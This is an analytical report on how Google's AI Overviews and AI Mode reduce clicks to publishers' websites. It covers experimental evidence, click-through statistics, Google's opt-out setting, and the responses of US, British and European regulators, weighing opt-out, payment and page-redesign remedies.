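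The explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Reddit lost clicks when people had only AI Mode, but AI Mode probably got too little use to have such a large effect. It had been open to the American public for only about ten weeks when the data ended, and months later it still handled only 0.34% of American searches. So few searches could eliminate the advantage only if the people making them were unusually important to Reddit's discussions. It seems more likely that something else changed in the summer of 2025, such as how Google displayed or ranked Reddit threads.

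Comments are also an imperfect measure of visits. Most people who reach Reddit from Google probably read a thread and leave without commenting, so comments could rise while visits fell. The 12% gain is therefore compatible with the fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured for AI Overviews. It is a good reason not to assume that every site loses, but it is weak evidence about what will happen to newspapers, because Reddit's visitors supply its content.

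### What site owners can see

#### One site that opted out

Before Google began reporting clicks from its AI features, Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search marketing, estimated them for one website by removing it from those features. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes the results over 28 days. The site's links disappeared from AI answers within an hour and returned almost as quickly when he opted back in.

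He compared total clicks with and without the AI links and estimated that people clicked on 0.9% of the AI links, compared with 0.4% of the site's links in Search overall. AI features accounted for about 10% of the times Google showed the site and about 21% of its clicks from Google.

These percentages come from very few clicks. Google had been showing the site's links in AI answers 500 to 1,000 times a day, so a rate of 0.9% is between 5 and 9 clicks a day. A popular new article could easily change the total by that much. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, reports that new posts improved the site's average position in Search during the test.

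Shepard also found that ordinary links got about 2.3% more clicks when the site appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. By his figures, that is about 15 clicks in a month. A site of this size could gain or lose 25 clicks by chance, so the effect may not exist.

The test estimates what a site gains by appearing in AI answers that people will see anyway. Shepard confirmed to Schwartz that AI Overviews still appeared on the results pages during the test, just without his site in them. So even if the 21% is right, it doesn't mean that AI features increased the site's traffic by that amount.

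Suppose a site received 100 clicks a day before AI answers existed and now receives 70, including 15 from links in those answers. Those links supply 21% of its traffic, and opting out would leave the site with 55 clicks a day, but even with the links it gets 30 fewer than before.

#### Ten sites and Google's 50%

Google's statistic that half of sites get a higher click-through rate from AI features can be true even though the combined AI rate was less than half the web rate in Southern's ten-site check on 1 December. Google counts each site once, while a combined rate gives more weight to sites that Google shows more often. If five small sites do better in AI features and five large ones do worse, half of the sites do better, but the combined rate will still be low.

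In Schwartz's separate set of ten sites, one site dominated the impressions but had only 68.5% of the clicks. Excluding it raises the combined click-through rate from 0.15% to about 0.66%. In any case, ten sites are far too few to test a claim about the whole web.

A later check helps explain why the AI click-through rate looked so low. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, found that links in AI features had a lower click-through rate than regular results across whole sites, but a higher one when the same pages were compared, for every type of page except homepages.

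This can happen because people who search for a site by name nearly always click on its homepage. Suppose Google shows a gardening site's homepage 1,000 times in regular results and gets 400 clicks, and shows its articles 9,000 times and gets 90. The regular click rate is 1% for the articles but 4.9% for the whole site. If AI features show only the articles, 5,000 times with 75 clicks, their click rate is 1.5%, which is higher than the regular rate for the articles but much lower than the regular rate for the whole site.

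Comparing the same pages is fairer to Google, but it can make AI features look too good, because AI answers usually appear above the regular links and reduce clicks on them. If an article's regular click rate fell from 3% to 1% after an AI answer appeared above it, an AI click rate of 1.5% would count in favor of AI features, even though it is half the original rate.

The AI rate may also include clicks that have little to do with the written answer. Wilson-Beales points out that an AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, the row of news headlines that Google also shows on ordinary results pages. Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as clicks from AI features. If they do, a newspaper could have a high AI rate even though hardly anyone clicked on the sources cited in the answer.

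## Whether the loss of clicks calls for a remedy

Publishers want regulators to intervene, but a loss of clicks doesn't settle whether they should. New products often take customers from old ones, and governments usually let them. The case for intervening also depends on what users gain, what choice publishers have and what happens to the web later:

1. Google writes its AI answers from publishers' pages.
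2. The answers reduce visits to those pages.
3. Users gain little from the answers.
4. Publishers can't keep their pages out of the answers without losing visibility in ordinary search.
5. With fewer visits, publishers will earn less and produce less that is worth reading.
6. So regulators should intervene.

Google accepts that its answers draw on publishers' pages, and the field experiments strongly support the claim that visits fall.

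The evidence that users gain little is weaker. Agarwal and Sen found that people were no happier with AI Overviews than without them, and much less happy with AI Mode, but a survey can miss small time savings. *The Rise of AI Search* cites two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate as with traditional search when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Those tools weren't AI Mode, but the results are a good reason not to assume that users gain nothing.

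Until June 2026, publishers had to give up visibility to keep out of AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains that a site had to either leave Google Search or block extracts from its pages, which kept them out of AI Overviews but also removed the text under its ordinary links. Google's new opt-out has removed most of this problem in Standard Search, but not in AI Mode.

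### Will publishers produce less?

The experiments can't show what will happen to publishing. Each involved about 1,000 people, and hardly any publisher would have noticed if all of them had stopped clicking. *The Rise of AI Search* treats weaker incentives to publish as a risk and calls for more research on whether AI search displaces publishers' traffic.

Losing clicks could make some articles unprofitable to publish. Suppose a gardening article costs $300 to write, gets all its visits from Google and earns $20 per thousand visits, so it needs 15,000 visits to break even. If AI answers remove a sixth of its visits, roughly the loss across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an article that would have had 20,000 visits gets about 16,700 and still makes money. One that would have had 17,000 gets about 14,200 and loses money. The effect on publishing therefore depends on how many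 articles are near the break-even point, which nobody has measured.

Whether the loss of clicks calls for a remedy also depends on which articles disappear. If ten sites publish much the same seven tips for first-time homebuyers, readers would lose little if three of those articles disappeared. They would lose more if the only reporter at a council meeting stopped going, and so would Google, because its AI would have no report to draw on.

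### The case against intervening

Copyright may not help publishers much. It protects an author's wording but not the facts, so an AI answer that explains in new words how to kill dandelions may be lawful. Agarwal and Sen say their experiment can't show whether an answer is too similar to a copyrighted page or whether Google's use is legally fair. Their results could still matter in court, because copyright law considers whether a new use replaces the original in its market.

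Google also doesn't owe any website its visitors. When it began showing the boiling point of water on the results page, some sites lost visits and searchers saved a click, and few people would want a regulator to reverse that. This argument is weaker because most publishers can't easily reach the same readers through another search engine. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search.

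Google has complained that British rules could restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals. The complaint has some merit, because ChatGPT also answers questions using publishers' pages. But a publisher can block ChatGPT without risking its main source of search traffic.

Short experiments can't measure the long-run benefit of AI answers, which could grow if people learn to use AI Mode better or Google improves it. This is a weak reason to do nothing, because the experiments also can't measure long-run harm to publishing, which would hurt users too.

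What a regulator has to prove depends on the remedy. It can justify an opt-out by showing that publishers depend on Google and had no real choice about the use of their pages. Making Google pay publishers or redesign its results is a bigger intervention, and should require better evidence of lasting harm than the experiments provide.

### Courts and regulators in December 2026

#### The United States

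In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had made the 2024 monopoly ruling, refused to order Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products. He had heard no testimony from publishers, and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence*, quotes the ruling and argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the evidence, though too late for that case.

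The experiment shows that publishers lose traffic, but not whether an opt-out would bring it back. Agarwal and Sen say the experiment also doesn't establish an antitrust violation, because they didn't study how to define the market or whether Google shut out competitors.

#### Britain

Britain has gone further. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA's decision of 3 June 2026 requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features and from AI training, to credit its sources clearly, and to give users a way to reach them. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December. By 3 March 2027 Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages.

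The rules protect publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers that Google shows to people in Britain. The CMA also expects Google to label visits that come from AI features. A publisher could then check whether those visitors read, subscribe or leave at once, without relying on Google's claim that they are "quality clicks".

The CMA turned down several of the publishers' requests. It did not require separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because it thought the extra complexity could make the choice harder. It also decided against making Google use separate crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) for search and AI, judging that this would work about as well as an opt-out but be less proportionate. On payment, it promised only to bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed.

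A second rule, in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features.

#### The European Union and elsewhere

The European Commission opened an antitrust case against Google on 9 December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the Commission is investigating whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers. European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use* reports the Commission's concern that Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without properly compensating them or letting them refuse. The case has no legal deadline.

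Google's opt-out may answer part of that concern. The Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use it and what commercial factors affected their decision, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). In October five French publisher groups added a complaint about AI Overviews, with evidence from a French launch on 22 July. Fines in the case can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026).

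This case is easy to confuse with the one in which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search gives better treatment to Google's own services, such as those for shopping and flights. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, points out that the finding does not cover AI Overviews.

Radsch adds that the competition authorities of Brazil and India are also examining how Google's AI search affects publishers.

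### How the opt-out works

Google's AI opt-out is a setting in Search Console. Google made it available worldwide on 31 August 2026, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google's *Search generative AI control* gives the terms.

A site stays in Google's AI features unless its owner changes the setting. If a gardening site opts out, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. It also stops using the site's pages to write answers in those features. The change generally takes a few days. Google can still answer a question about weeds from other gardening sites, and the answer may look much the same.

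Site owners can't opt out of AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews, but they can choose a different setting for part of a site. A newspaper could withhold its recipes, for example, and leave its news available. The setting doesn't stop Google from training AI models on the pages. Site owners have to use a separate control, Google-Extended, to do that. Even under the British rules, Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned.

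Opting out hurts a site more in AI Mode than in Standard Search. On an ordinary results page, the gardening site keeps its usual link below the overview. AI Mode normally has no list of ordinary links, so a site that opts out disappears from the page. That matters little while few people use AI Mode. If it became Google's main page, publishers would again have to choose between supplying the AI with content and losing visibility in search.

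### Does opting out cost ordinary clicks?

Google says it doesn't use the opt-out setting to rank sites elsewhere in Search, and the CMA forbids it from undermining the opt-out in that way. The CMA also added a rule against retaliation, because publishers feared that Google might push them down the results in other countries. But a site could still lose ordinary clicks even if its ranking doesn't change.

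The most immediate risk is to news sites. When an AI Overview contains a Top Stories box, the opt-out may remove a site from the box as well as from the written answer. When Google showed Top Stories in American results for trending news, the box was inside an overview 15.5% of the time, with no second box outside it, according to data Search Engine Journal reported from NewzDash, which sells tracking tools to publishers. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks sites that opt out will probably lose those places. Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hasn't published its sample size.

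Suppose Shehata is right and a newspaper gets 30% of its search clicks from Top Stories. If those clicks are spread evenly across trending results, the newspaper would lose nearly 5% of its search clicks (15.5% of 30%) by opting out. That could be more than it gets from links in the written answers.

Agarwal and Sen warn that if appearing in AI answers helps a site rank better over time, opting out would gradually reduce its ordinary traffic too. Little evidence supports this so far, since the small gain in ordinary clicks in Shepard's one-site test could have been chance.

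Most publishers seem to have waited. "Everyone is holding off," Chris Dicker, chief executive of the publisher Candr Media, said in comments that Abu-Fadel reported in November, before Google released its click data. Wilson-Beales warns that a site's clicks from AI features are the traffic it risks by opting out, and that it may lose less than that. Some of those readers would find the site through its ordinary link.

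### Opt-out, payment or redesign

Agarwal and Sen's results allow a rough comparison of how each remedy would affect traffic. Overviews reduce clicks to websites by about 25 for every 100 searches that trigger one. Of the 37 clicks that remain, only about 3 are on links inside the overview.

| Change | Clicks to websites per 100 searches with an overview |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| One site opts out | About 37 |
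| Google pays publishers | 37 |
| People click links inside overviews twice as often | 40 |
| Google moves overviews below the top results | Up to about 62 |

If one site opts out, total clicks barely change because Google still shows the overview. The 25 lost clicks would come back only if so many sites opted out that Google could no longer write a good answer and stopped showing one. A site that opts out before the others loses its links in the AI answer, and its competitors take its place.

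The CMA hopes that the opt-out will give publishers more bargaining power with Google. It probably will for a newspaper with stories that nobody else has. A gardening site whose advice on weeds appears on a hundred other sites has much less to bargain with. Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London argue that an opt-out would be ineffective, and they called for compulsory licensing in their response to the CMA. They argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined EU copyright law, which gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee.

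Paying publishers would replace lost income but would not bring back visits. A payment at the earlier estimate of 22 to 77 cents per 100 searches with overviews would cover the lost display advertising but not the lost subscribers. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could make publishers more dependent on Google, and that small publishers might be unable to negotiate a deal.

Paying publishers can also weaken the opt-out. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that under new deals with Google, publishers can't opt out of AI indexing. A publisher that signs one can no longer threaten to opt out, and that threat may have been its best argument for a higher price in the next deal.

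Changing the design of the page is the most direct way to restore clicks, but better source links alone would do little. People would have to click the links inside overviews about nine times as often as they do now to make up for the 25 lost clicks. *The Rise of AI Search* proposes linking every important claim to the passage that supports it. This would help readers check answers, but it seems very unlikely to increase clicks ninefold.

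Moving the overview down the page looks more promising, because Agarwal and Sen found that only overviews at the top reduced clicks. The gain could be smaller than the table suggests, since Google chooses where each overview appears. Users would probably lose little, because they didn't miss the overviews when the extension hid them.

Even so, regulators have good reason to be careful about dictating how Google designs its pages. The CMA declined to prescribe how Google should display its sources, partly because a rigid rule could make the page worse for users. Google had argued that strict rules on crediting sources could force it to show dozens of irrelevant links and send publishers fewer clicks.

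In AI Mode, the equivalent change would be to put the ordinary links back on the page. The Washington Post's readers opened slightly more articles with this layout, but every article was the Post's own. Neither experiment on Google tested a version of AI Mode that kept the ordinary links.
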